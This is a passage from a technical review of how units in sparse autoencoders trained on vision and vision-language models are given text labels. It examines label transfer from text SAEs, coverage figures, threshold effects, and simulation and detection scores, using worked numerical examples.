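The share of units with matching descriptions rose towards the later layers for both SAE units and the model's original neurons. The evidence for this trend is modest because Rajaram and colleagues sampled 25 SAE units per layer, which gives each share a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

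*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) provides tentative evidence in the same direction without human raters. It compares the top 1 percent of units that LLaVA 1.5 activates for images and for text of the same ImageNet class, and finds some overlap for most of the classes examined. This overlap shows that images and text share units, but not that one label describes both uses.

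A shared unit's layer also affects how much the unit can influence the model's answer. Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, presumably because the text tokens had already taken up the image information. The model therefore makes little further use of the image tokens in the layers with the most multimodal units. A label for a unit in these layers may correctly describe the images that activate it, even if that activation hardly influences the answer.

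### Single-modality units and the links between them

In CLIP-type models, an SAE on the final vectors also receives both images and texts, but its units rarely respond to both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 with the captioned photographs of the COCO collection. They gave each unit $i$ a modality score,

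$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i^{\mathrm{img}}]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i^{\mathrm{img}}] + \mathbb{E}[z_i^{\mathrm{txt}}]},$$

where the two expectations are the unit's average activations on images and on texts. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9. In all four models the scores pile up near 0 and 1, and the units that carry most of the activation are almost all at the extremes.

To test whether these units encode only the type of input, image or text, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each decoder direction to separate image vectors from text vectors. Many directions did little better than guessing, so they must encode something else.

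The SAE's selection step can leave such a unit active for only one modality. Suppose a unit scores 3.0 on a photograph of a kitchen and 2.6 on its caption, and the SAE keeps only units that score at least 2.8. The unit is then active for the photograph but not for the caption, although both contain its concept. An explainer that uses activations would label it an image unit. The naming rule of Rao and colleagues uses only the decoder direction, so it might still find the right word.

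To find units that belong together across modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a bridge score for each pair,

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\mathrm{img}}\, z_j^{\mathrm{txt}}\big]\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

The expectation is over matching image-caption pairs, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the decoder directions. If the image unit's activation is 2 and the text unit's is 3 on a matching pair, and the cosine is 0.5, that pair contributes 3. The score is high only if the units activate together and their directions are similar. For example, a text unit for "banana" is linked to several image units for bananas, and a surfboard image unit is linked to a group of related descriptions.

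These links could supply labels, since the captions that activate a text unit probably describe what the linked image unit responds to. However, the evidence for the links consists only of examples. The score also grows with activation size, so it favours units that activate often or strongly.

Even a correct label for a rare unit may describe a unit that the next training run won't produce. When the researchers trained five SAEs of 4,096 units on the same SigLIP 2 vectors with different random starts, the average similarity of matched units was only 0.16. It was 0.92 for the 512 units with the most activation, which carry about 99 percent of the total activation.

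### Borrowing labels from a text SAE

Researchers have already labelled many SAEs for text models, and the language model in a VLM usually starts out as one of those models. If image tokens activate the same units as words do, the existing labels should carry over without any new explainer.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, in an Alignment Forum post that they call work in progress, ran 100 images from each CIFAR-100 class through a small LLaVA model built on Gemma 2B and read the labels of the units that most images in a class shared. At layer 0, the earliest they examined, few of the labels they list fitted the images. The label of the most common unit for dolphins was about cooking recipes and server deployment, although the one for skyscrapers was about real estate listings and office spaces. By layer 10, 88 of the 100 dolphin images shared a unit whose label was about underwater animals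 and marine research.

A borrowed label can go wrong even in a layer where most labels fit. At layer 12, a unit labelled as terms related to cloud computing appeared for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. The label may well be accurate for the texts it was based on, which probably used "cloud" mostly in its computing sense. A second SAE, trained on an instruction-tuned version of the model, had a unit for the word "cloud" in various contexts, which would fit both senses.

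Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the effect of layer depth in a more controlled setup. They froze CLIP's vision encoder and the language model Gemma-2-2B-it and trained only a linear projector between them, so the language model's text SAEs still fitted it. At each layer they took the three most active units across the image tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched something in the image. The share of images with a match, or matching rate, rose steeply and levelled off around layer 18 of 26, as did the SAE's ability to reconstruct the image tokens.

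Training most VLMs also updates the language model, which can change what a unit responds to. Batra and colleagues adapted text SAEs to three VLMs and compared each unit's decoder direction before and after the adaptation. Between 5 and 20 percent of the units, depending on the model, both responded to visual input and were in the quarter whose directions had changed most. The old labels of these units most need rechecking. The percentages don't measure how many units changed their meaning, because the cut-off always selects a quarter of the units, however much their directions changed.

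### Training the projector to fit the labels

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, make image tokens fit the text SAE from the start. Their method, VISTA, also freezes the vision encoder and the language model and trains a linear projector, but it adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e_v^l) - e_v^l \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

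The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$, is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words in captions and answers. In the second, $e_v^l$ is the image tokens at layer $l$ of the language model, $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ is the text SAE for that layer, and $M$ is the set of the first five layers. An SAE trained on text can rebuild a vector well only if it resembles the vectors that text produces, so the projector learns to make image tokens that resemble text closely enough for the SAE to rebuild them.

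Only the first term, which requires correct answers about the image, pushes the projector towards units with the right meaning. Under the second term, a patch of a dog could activate units for furniture, and the penalty would be small as long as the SAE rebuilt the vector accurately. Good reconstruction therefore can't show that the labels fit, so VISTA needs the matching rate to test this.

The added term roughly tripled the matching rate on average across layers, with DINOv2 as the vision encoder and Gemma-2-2B-it as the language model. Kravets and colleagues report a rate of 0.63 on images like those in training and 0.58 on 500 images that include sketches, paintings and clip art, so the match does not depend on photographs. Without the term, the rate improves in the later layers of Gemma but stays low throughout LLaMA-3.1-8B, so Venhoff and colleagues' finding of late alignment does not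 hold for every language model.

### What a matching rate of 0.63 shows

An image counts as a match if at least one of three labels fits, so the matching rate can be much higher than the share of individual labels that are right. That share is between 21 percent, if exactly one label fits each matching image, and 63 percent, if all three do. Someone who reads a single borrowed label needs to know this share rather than the matching rate.

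Unrelated labels would also score above zero. If a random label fits a random image with probability $q$, and the three labels are independent, the expected matching rate is

$$1 - (1 - q)^3 .$$

For $q = 0.05$ this is 0.14, for $q = 0.1$ it is 0.27, and for $q = 0.28$ it reaches 0.63. A $q$ of 0.28 is high for specific labels such as "underwater animals", but broad ones such as "references to physical structures or buildings" fit many photographs. Kravets and colleagues report no score for unrelated labels, which one could measure cheaply by showing the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each image with the three labels from another image.

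The projector trained without the SAE term is a partial control. The same judge gave it a much lower rate, so leniency alone can't explain the difference. However, the extra term may push image tokens towards frequently active text units with broad labels, which would raise the rate without making the labels more informative. Venhoff and colleagues guarded against this by removing units that activated on more than 5 percent of their images or more than 0.5 percent of the text data. The VISTA paper's description of the measure includes no such filter.

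Kravets and colleagues obtained separate evidence by steering the model's descriptions of 100 COCO images. Subtracting a labelled direction, such as "cat", from the patches that contained the object removed it from the description in 96 cases, compared with 12 for the projector trained without the SAE term. Adding the direction of another object replaced the original in 87 cases, compared with 3 for the other projector. However, in 49 of the 96 removals, the new description contained invented details, such as a person sitting where the cat had been.

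These results make it unlikely that the labels are mostly arbitrary. However, the results cover common objects with clear names, and a direction can change the output even if the image did not originally activate it. Replacement is especially weak evidence that the image activated the direction, since adding "dog" to tokens that resemble text may produce the word "dog" whatever the picture shows.

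### Where in the image a borrowed label applies

A unit's label can name an object in the image even when the patch that most activates the unit lies outside that object. Kravets and colleagues tested for this by measuring localisation accuracy on 380 COCO images. They took the three most active units per layer, kept those whose labels named an object present in the image, and checked whether the patch that most activated each unit lay inside the object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B-it, the accuracy was 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA (another encoder trained without text) and 0.201 for CLIP.

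The measure leaves out every label that doesn't fit the image, so it doesn't measure how often labels are right. Its scores also need to be compared with chance. If the boxes cover a fifth of the image on average, a randomly chosen patch would score 0.20, the same as CLIP. The researchers do not report the size of the boxes.

CLIP's score also depends on the language model. It was 0.261 with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.642 with Gemma-2-9B, while DINOv2 stayed above 0.91 with all three language models. Even in CLIP's best result, more than a third of the patches were outside the object. Labelling methods that mask inactive patches in CLIP-based models such as LLaVA may have the same problem, although its size may differ because LLaVA uses a different projector and training. Han and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside CLIP.

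### Labels for a different model

VISTA's labels describe a model that Kravets and colleagues trained with an extra loss term to suit the labelling. This term changes both what the projector sends to the language model and the model's answers. With DINOv2, accuracy on the question-answering benchmark GQA fell from 43.5 to 42.1 percent for Gemma-2-2B but rose from 41.0 to 51.6 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

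This can be worthwhile for someone building a new VLM, since the labels come with the text SAE and the projector needs training anyway. The full training takes about 200 to 290 A100 hours. Someone who wants to understand an existing VLM gains much less. Its image tokens may not activate the labelled text units consistently, as in the unconstrained LLaMA model, and retraining the projector would replace the representations they want to understand. Text SAEs may also have no unit for a visual pattern that people rarely write about. Kravets and colleagues expect rare concepts to activate broader and less precise units, which would give a vague label to something the vision encoder represents precisely.

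## How many units receive a usable label

Coverage is the share of units that receive a label passing a stated test. If the label of unit $i$ has the score $s_i$, the coverage of a set of units $U$ at the threshold $t$ is

$$C(t) = \frac{\text{number of units in } U \text{ with } s_i \ge t}{\text{number of units in } U}.$$

The published share of vision SAE units that receive a usable label ranges from less than 1 percent to about 60 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the test, threshold and denominator used.

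### Which units to count

The share of units that receive a label is informative only if the labels are tested, because an explainer that always outputs a label will cover every unit, whether or not its labels are accurate. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), GPT-5.5 writes a label for each unit from the 25 training images that activate it most. The number of labels is therefore just the number of units that have activating images.

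The share of units with a usable label can be calculated over the whole dictionary, the live units or a group picked for study. Coverage of the dictionary measures how much of the SAE is usable, while coverage of live units measures how well the labelling works on units that activate. The two can differ. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares SAEs on several vision models. CLIP's SAE had the largest share of dead units, but it also had the highest semanticity score, a measure of human interpretability, among the foundation models.

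Whether a unit counts as live also depends on the data used to test it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 units for the text model Gemma 2 9B. About 15 percent of the units never activated, and 30 percent activated 200 times or fewer. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1 and 15 percent. Working vision units could similarly look dead when the test images differ from the SAE's training images.

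Coverage is hardest to estimate from results for selected units. Gu and colleagues first removed units that were dead, almost dead, active on too many inputs or mostly active on backgrounds. They then drew 1,000 at random from the remaining units that had five suitable image pairs. Their results describe the pool they sampled from, and one would need to know its size to estimate coverage for the whole dictionary.

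### The effect of a stricter threshold

Raising the score threshold leaves fewer labels, but the average score of those that remain is higher. If five labels score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their average is 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 keeps three labels with an average of 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps only the label that scores 0.9.

This would happen even if the scores were random numbers. So a higher average on the score used for filtering is not evidence of better labels, and the remaining labels need to be checked with a different score. The two scores may well give different results. Chiaburu and colleagues found that common interpretability metrics for vision SAEs did not correlate with one another or with a score based on predicting activations from labels.

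The threshold can greatly change coverage. For example, the number of units that Lanza and colleagues would count as multimodal falls by about 90 percent when the required similarity rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

A statistical test doesn't settle where to put the threshold. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests each unit by asking a judge to find the one sample out of five that does not activate it, so guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Of 141 units, 61 did significantly better than guessing at the 5 percent level, but about seven would pass by chance if all 141 were meaningless. At the median of 42 trials per unit, a unit passes if about a third of the judge's answers are right. The study instead requires 50 percent accuracy, which is much better evidence that the unit has a recognisable meaning.

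### About 5,000 of 7,690 units

Ferrando and colleagues provide the clearest coverage figure for a VLM's vision encoder. For each live unit in the SAE on Gemma 3's middle layer, they had three labels, from top images, steering and the hybrid method. They selected and filtered the labels as follows:

1. Each evaluation metric ranks the three labels.
2. The label with the lowest total rank wins, and a random choice breaks ties.
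3. The unit is dropped if its winning label has a region overlap (IoU) below 0.2 or a synthetic activation score below 0.3. The second score is the unit's average activation on images generated from the label.

This left around 5,000 units, about 65 percent of the 7,690 live units and 61 percent of all 8,192 units in the dictionary.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the same scores are used to choose the best of three labels and to determine whether it passes. Each score depends partly on luck, such as which images the generator produces. Suppose a useless label has a 10 percent chance of passing. If a unit has three such labels with independent scores, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27 percent. The real bias should be smaller, since the three labels are often similar and the top-ranked label isn't always one that passes. Part of the gain from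 using three labels is genuine, because three attempts are more likely to include a good label than one. Choosing the label on one set of images and filtering on another would remove the bias.

The threshold of 0.3 on the synthetic activation score rejects unrelated labels better than the IoU threshold of 0.2, though it does little against contextual bias. In a control on 1,000 units, Ferrando and colleagues steered with random directions instead of the units' own. The resulting labels had an average IoU of 0.149, not far below the threshold, while labels from ordinary steering averaged 0.204. On the synthetic activation score, the random-direction labels averaged only 0.008.

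The threshold of 0.3 can't be reused for other SAEs, because it is in raw activation units. The methods' average scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 at Gemma's middle layer, from 1.45 to 2.16 at its later layer, and from 0.14 to 0.25 for InternVL3. The same threshold would probably accept most labels at the later layer and reject most of InternVL3's, whatever their quality.

It may also disadvantage some units in an SAE relative to others. The score is typically a mean over all patches, so a unit for a small object could fail even with a perfect label. Comparing each unit's score with its own average on real activating images would avoid both problems.

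Coverage also doesn't tell how many of the remaining labels are right. If a share $r$ of all labels is right, and the test passes a share $p$ of the right ones and $q$ of the wrong ones, then

$$C = rp + (1 - r)q.$$

With $C = 0.65$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, about 69 percent of all labels and 95 percent of those that pass are right. With $q = 0.4$, those shares fall to 50 and 69 percent. Ferrando and colleagues do not report $q$. One could estimate it for unrelated labels by giving each unit another unit's label and applying the same filter, but nearly right labels would pass more often than unrelated ones.

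### 140 names in a dictionary of 6,144

Zaigrajew and colleagues report a much lower figure for CLIP. Their Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each image vector several times during training, with a different number of active units each time, and the loss adds up the errors. They named the units with the nearest-word rule of Rao and colleagues, using frequent single words from web captions, and kept a name only if it met three conditions:

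- The cosine between the word and the unit's decoder direction is above 0.42.
- This cosine is more than twice that of the second-best match.
- The word is the unit's best match, so that each unit has only one name.

The table shows how many units met all three conditions at each dictionary size. A larger $\lambda$ or a smaller $k$ makes the SAE sparser. The two Matryoshka variants differ in whether training gives extra weight to reconstructions from few units.

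| SAE | 6,144 units | 12,288 units | 24,576 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 29 | 19 | 7 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 216 | 197 | 203 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| TopK, $k = 128$ | 211 | 226 | 231 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| Matryoshka, extra weight | 140 | 132 | 121 |
| Matryoshka, equal weight | 125 | 128 | 98 |

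The 140 names cover 2.3 percent of the smallest dictionary, and the 121 names cover 0.5 percent of the largest. (The paper gives the total at the smallest size as 37,445 neurons, which doesn't match a dictionary of 6,144. It may be the number of words in the vocabulary, since the percentages in the same passage fit that reading.)

These low figures reflect the filter more than the units. The second condition, as worded, rejects a unit for blue if its cosine is 0.55 with "blue" and 0.50 with "bleu". Zaigrajew and colleagues mention such near-duplicates in the vocabulary as a reason not to draw definitive conclusions from the counts. Without the second condition, 237 units of the first Matryoshka SAE would pass instead of 140.

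The cosine threshold depends just as heavily on whether the SAE's learned offset is subtracted from the word vectors. The researchers subtracted it at first, as the SAE does with its inputs, and the highest cosines were only about 0.15 to 0.2, so almost no name would have passed. Without the subtraction, good matches scored above 0.42. The subtraction could therefore reduce coverage to almost zero, even though more than 95 percent of the words had the same best unit either way.

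An SAE with more named units is not necessarily better overall. The TopK SAE with $k = 64$ has 238 named units and the Matryoshka SAE has 140, but the TopK SAE leaves 17 percent of the variance in the image vectors unexplained, compared with 0.7 percent for the Matryoshka SAE. Zaigrajew and colleagues take the higher counts of sparser SAEs as support for the idea that sparsity makes units specialise.

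For the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, quadrupling the dictionary size adds few or no names. The vocabulary may contain few words that can pass, or the extra units may have no simple meaning. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that larger dictionaries can weaken the match between units and human-annotated concepts, on both CLIP and DINOv2. But in text models, Paulo and colleagues found higher label scores for SAEs with more units.

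### More accurate labels for fewer units

Lanza and colleagues examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 units in LLaVA's language model. They obtained 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal hypotheses, covering 58 percent of these units. Only 602 units, or 12 percent, received a visual or multimodal hypothesis. The image-only baseline of Zhang and colleagues produced visual hypotheses for 1,391 units, or 28 percent.

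The new hypotheses passed the ranking test far more often. The table shows roughly how many units have a passing visual label, calculated from each pass rate and the number of hypotheses. The estimates are rounded to the nearest ten and assume that the new method's pass rates apply to all 602 hypotheses.

| Top $n$ | Baseline, CLIP | Lanza and colleagues, CLIP | Baseline, ALIGN | Lanza and colleagues, ALIGN |
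|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 (15%) | 270 (45%) | 180 (13%) | 280 (47%) |
| 2 | 310 (22%) | 370 (61%) | 280 (20%) | 390 (65%) |
| 3 | 360 (26%) | 420 (69%) | 330 (24%) | 420 (69%) |
| 4 | 400 (29%) | 450 (75%) | 360 (26%) | 450 (74%) |
| 5 | 430 (31%) | 480 (79%) | 380 (27%) | 480 (80%) |

With CLIP at the strictest setting, the pass rate triples, but the number of passing labels rises by only about 30 percent. This gain disappears after correcting for the smaller number of competing hypotheses. At an equally difficult cutoff, the baseline would have about 320 passing labels with CLIP and 295 with ALIGN. The new method therefore makes a given visual label more trustworthy, but it doesn't clearly increase the number of units with a passing label.

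Coverage also changed with the image set. Of the first 1,000 units, 743 received a hypothesis with the LLaVA-NeXT data and 603 with a subset of COCO.

The same figures make it risky to extrapolate to the full dictionary. If 743 of the first 1,000 units received a hypothesis (74 percent), only 2,150 of the next 4,000 did (54 percent). The order of units in a TopK SAE is normally arbitrary, and random variation can't explain such a large gap, for which the paper gives no reason. A random sample from the whole dictionary would be a safer basis for an estimate than the first 5,000 units.

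### Ways to raise coverage

The simplest way to label more units is to search more images for exemplars. Ferrando and colleagues measured how this affects average label scores, but not how many additional units pass the filter. A larger image set should help most with the number that pass.

A second labelling method can also increase the share of units with a usable label. For the DINOv3 face units of Meissen and colleagues, random contrast images alone produce labels with a detection F1 above 75 percent for 34 percent of units. Adding counterfactual pairs and keeping the better label for each unit raises this share to 45 percent, although this selection inflates the figure too.

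One can instead keep only the units on which two labelling methods agree. Ferrando and colleagues found a link between agreement and label scores, which supports this approach. The link is better evidence than a rise in the average of a score used for filtering, because the label scores are calculated without using the similarity of the two labels.

The filter achieves this quality by labelling fewer units. Suppose each method is right for 60 percent of units, and their errors are independent. Both are then right for 36 percent, exactly one for 48 percent and neither for 16 percent. If two wrong labels agree 5 percent of the time, the filter keeps about 37 percent of units, and 98 percent of the kept labels are right. If wrong labels agree half the time, only 82 percent of the kept labels are right. The second case is plausible because the same VLM writes both labels and may be biased the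 same way in both, for example towards naming birds.

Discarding units whose two labels disagree mainly loses units for which one label is right, such as the branch unit. These are exactly the cases in which steering helps, so a disagreement is a reason to test both labels rather than discard the unit. Ferrando and colleagues plot the scores but don't report how many units remain at each threshold.

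Polysemantic units need a different remedy, a label that names more than one concept. If a unit responds equally to parrots and tulips, the label "parrots" misses half of its activating images, while "parrots or tulips" could pass. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* already generates a hypothesis for each cluster of images. However, a long enough list of alternatives will fit almost any set of exemplars, so the combined label has to pass a test on new images. No published result seems to show how much combined labels increase the share of SAE units in a VLM that receive a usable label.

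Some units that fail as detectors may still have a usable output label. Paulo and colleagues found a text unit whose activating texts had no simple description but which made the model write words about reputation. Across units, scores for input labels were slightly negatively correlated with scores for effects on the output. Counting units with either kind of label would therefore raise coverage in text models, but no corresponding measurement exists for vision units.

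### Leaving a unit unlabelled

Some systems deliberately leave units unlabelled. In the systems of Zhang and colleagues and Lanza and colleagues, the explainer can abstain before any test. Paulo and colleagues instead discard labels that score badly, because they expect units without a simple meaning to receive labels with poor scores.

Skipping a unit without proposing a label saves the work of testing one, but units skipped by mistake go unnoticed. Lanza and colleagues' explainer gave no hypothesis for 2,107 of the 5,000 units. Some of these probably have no recognisable meaning, while others may have had too few activating samples or a pattern that the explainer missed. Forcing the explainer to label a random sample of these units and scoring the labels on new images would give a rough estimate of how many it was wrong to skip. The vision studies report how many labels they obtained, but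 not how often the explainer was right to skip a unit.

### Weighting units by how often they activate

Counting every unit equally gives a unit that activates on one image in 100,000 the same weight as one that activates on every image. An alternative is to weight each unit by the share of patches $f_i$ on which it is active:

$$C_{\mathrm{w}}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i \in U,\; s_i \ge t} f_i}{\sum_{i \in U} f_i}.$$

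For a TopK SAE, weighted coverage is the share of the $k$ active units on an average patch that have a usable label. It can differ widely from the share of live units that have one. Suppose 20 of Gemma's 7,690 live units are each active on half of all patches and have no usable label, while all the others have one. Then 99.7 percent of live units have a usable label. But the 20 units account for 10 of the 25 active units on an average patch, so weighted coverage is 60 percent.

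Label coverage can be much higher when units are weighted by their total activation. In the SigLIP 2 SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues, labelling only the 512 units with the most activation would cover 12.5 percent of the units but nearly all of the activation.

The weighted figure is suited to interpreting what an SAE finds in a typical image. Someone searching the dictionary for a rare concept, such as an unusual tissue defect, needs the unweighted figure. Neither is ideal for explaining a model's decisions, because a frequently active unit may have little influence on the answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* selects units by their estimated importance for classifying each image, and such estimates could be used as weights.

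Coverage could be lower than the usual figures if units were weighted by how often they activate. The Boltz-1 study found almost no clearly interpretable units among those that activate most often, and Gu and colleagues removed frequently active units before their evaluation. It is not known whether frequently active vision units are equally hard to label. None of the coverage figures above for vision units is weighted this way, although the scan that finds the exemplars already provides the activation counts.

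## Testing a label by predicting when the unit activates

A good label lets someone who knows nothing else about a unit predict when it will activate. Two tests from work on text models measure this. In simulation, a judge reads the label and predicts how strongly the unit activates at each position in a text or image. In detection, the judge predicts only whether the unit activates anywhere in the text or image.

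### Simulation in text models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 first read text excerpts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a label. It then received the label and excerpts without activations, and predicted the activation on every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_p$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_p$:

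$$r = \frac{\sum_p (a_p - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_p - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_p (a_p - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_p (\hat{a}_p - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

The bars denote averages over all positions. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, even if every prediction is double the real value, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Most neurons scored poorly. According to Bau Lab's course notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability*, neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. Directions the researchers optimised for a high score reached 0.718, so the test can give high scores when a direction is easy to describe.

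Researchers usually compute the score on the excerpts that activate the unit most, mixed with random ones. This makes the score insensitive to labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues note, for example, that the label "stop" got a high score for the "don't stop" unit. Both labels predict the same tokens in the top excerpts, and random excerpts seldom contain the word "stop". For this reason, EleutherAI, the research group that developed the detection test, describes simulation as biased towards recall. A label can also be too narrow, such as "stop after don't" for a unit that also activates after "won't".

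*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same GPT-4 labels, requiring the neuron to activate on all texts about the concept and on no others. It found high error rates even among the labels with the most confident scores. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short summary of the original work, OpenAI's researchers caution that their high-scoring labels could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because the labels only describe a correlation.

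### Detection as a cheaper test

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. They argue that an SAE unit is off almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is on or off. Predicting the unit's average non-zero activation whenever it should be on, and zero otherwise, would capture most of that variation.

For each unit, the test used 100 excerpts that activated it, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, received the label and five shuffled excerpts at a time, and output 1 or 0 for each excerpt to predict whether it activated the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions.

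The yes-or-no format saves a lot of computation. For 100 excerpts, detection takes about 17,000 input tokens, while simulation takes 105,000 if the judge predicts all activations in one pass and 497,000 if it predicts them one at a time. With Llama 70B, the estimated cost for 100,000 units is $588 for detection, $3,600 for one-pass simulation and $18,700 for one-at-a-time simulation. One-pass simulation also requires the judge's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the providers of leading closed models do not supply.

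Paulo and colleagues also scored randomly assigned labels to see how a meaningless label would do. The random labels had a median score of 0.51, with the middle half between 0.45 and 0.58. Real labels had a median of 0.74, with the middle half between 0.63 and 0.85. The middle halves don't overlap, but a quarter of the random labels scored 0.58 or more, so a single label with a score of 0.58 could easily be worthless.

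Detection and simulation measure different things, and the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.44 over 800 labels. Simulation depends on finding the right tokens, while detection depends on recognising the right kind of text. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, described the unit's token well but its context badly. The judge scored 0.90 at telling whether tokens were correctly marked, but 0.43, below chance, on whole excerpts.

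### Detection with images

Meissen and colleagues adapted detection to image-level SAE units. For each unit, they sampled up to 100 images with a positive activation and an equal number without, all from a test set not used to write the label. GPT-4.1 received the label and a series of these images, and predicted with a 1 or 0 whether each image activated the unit. Comparing these predictions with the unit's actual activations gives precision, recall and F1.

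With 200 images per unit, testing the 512 face units takes about 100,000 judgements, and testing every unit in an SAE with 131,072 units would take 26 million. Testing every unit is feasible for dictionaries of moderate size. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) labelled 16,299 of 16,384 units and scored the labels with detection F1, using 50 examples to write each label and 200 others to test it.

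SAE units have no known correct labels, so the researchers checked the method on 14 face attributes annotated in the dataset, such as eyeglasses, beard and closed eyes. For each attribute, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in DINOv3's vectors that best predicts the attribute. They then treated that direction like a unit, used the pipeline to generate a label for it, and scored both the generated label and the attribute's true name. The generated labels had an average F1 of 85.2 percent, compared with 88.2 percent for the true names.

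The true names score below 100 partly because the test compares the judge with the probe, which makes mistakes. Some attributes are also fuzzy because the researchers had to choose cut-offs for continuous properties such as hair colour. For these 14 attributes, 88.2 is therefore a realistic benchmark for a good label.

Meissen and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that the pipeline recovers known concepts and that the score measures label quality faithfully. The pipeline did recover most of the attributes, but it labelled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick", and its label for "dark hair" described uncovered hair instead of the colour. An average gap of 3 points over 14 attributes totals 42 points, so these two labels could each have scored 21 points below the true name if the other twelve had matched theirs. The paper reports only the averages, which don't show whether the test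 caught the two errors.

The check also includes no deliberately wrong labels, so it doesn't show how low a bad label would score on these images. It covers only attributes that have everyday names and that a linear probe can find, but many SAE units may have neither property.

### How to read an F1 of 60 to 70

The SAE units scored much lower than the known attributes, mostly between 60 and 70 percent. What such a value means depends on how one calculates F1. On a balanced set, a judge that answers yes to every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Its F1 for the activating images is

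$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67,$$

although its accuracy is only 0.5. If the published scores were of this kind, a judge that ignored the images could match them.

The alternative is to average two F1 scores, one for the activating images and one for the non-activating images. The table shows the scores that four judges would get on a balanced set.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1, activating images only | F1, average of both classes |
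|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always says no | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is right on two thirds of each class | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Meissen and colleagues don't state which version they use, but their results suggest it is the average. For the label "Polka dot patterned clothing", they report a precision of 0.845, a recall of 0.800 and an F1 of 0.793. The F1 of a single class lies between its precision and its recall, so 0.793 is only possible as an average over both classes. A judge that always answers yes would therefore score 33 percent, and scores of 60 to 70 percent are well above what constant answers or guessing would give.

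The scores are still far from perfect. With random contrast images, recall averaged over both classes was 67.5 percent for faces, 69.2 percent for tissue and 70.6 percent for satellite images. On a balanced set, this average equals accuracy, so the judge was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

These averages also combine labels with very different scores. "Eyeglasses" and "Wide-brimmed hats" both scored 0.98, while "Neutral or Negative Facial Expressions" scored 0.45. An average of 66 therefore doesn't show how well a typical label scores.

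Some labels may score lower than they deserve because the test counts every positive activation as "on", however weak. Suppose a label fits 90 percent of the images that activate a unit strongly, 20 percent of those that activate it weakly, and 5 percent of those that don't activate it. If half the activating images activate the unit only weakly, the judge finds 55 percent of all activating images, and the averaged F1 is 0.74. Because this score combines strong and weak activations, it doesn't show how well the label fits the strong ones.

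Averaging over both classes hides whether a label is too broad or too narrow, which separate figures for each class would show. The label "Old Wooden Interior Background" had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. With 100 images in each class, a label that was much too narrow would produce these values, to within rounding, if the judge matched it to nine activating images and no others. A label that was much too broad would produce the same values if the judge matched it to all 100 activating images and 91 of the others.

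A high score also doesn't mean a unit is useful. The tissue label "Blurred tissue architecture" scored 0.95, so it predicts the unit's activation very well, but the unit responds to a flaw in the images and not to anything about the disease.

### What random negatives hide

Detection usually draws the non-activating images at random, and for rare units this makes it hard to notice when a label is too broad. Suppose a set of 1,000 images includes 40 dogs, ten of which are golden retrievers. A unit activates only on the ten golden retrievers, and the explainer labels it "dog". Assume the judge recognises every dog.

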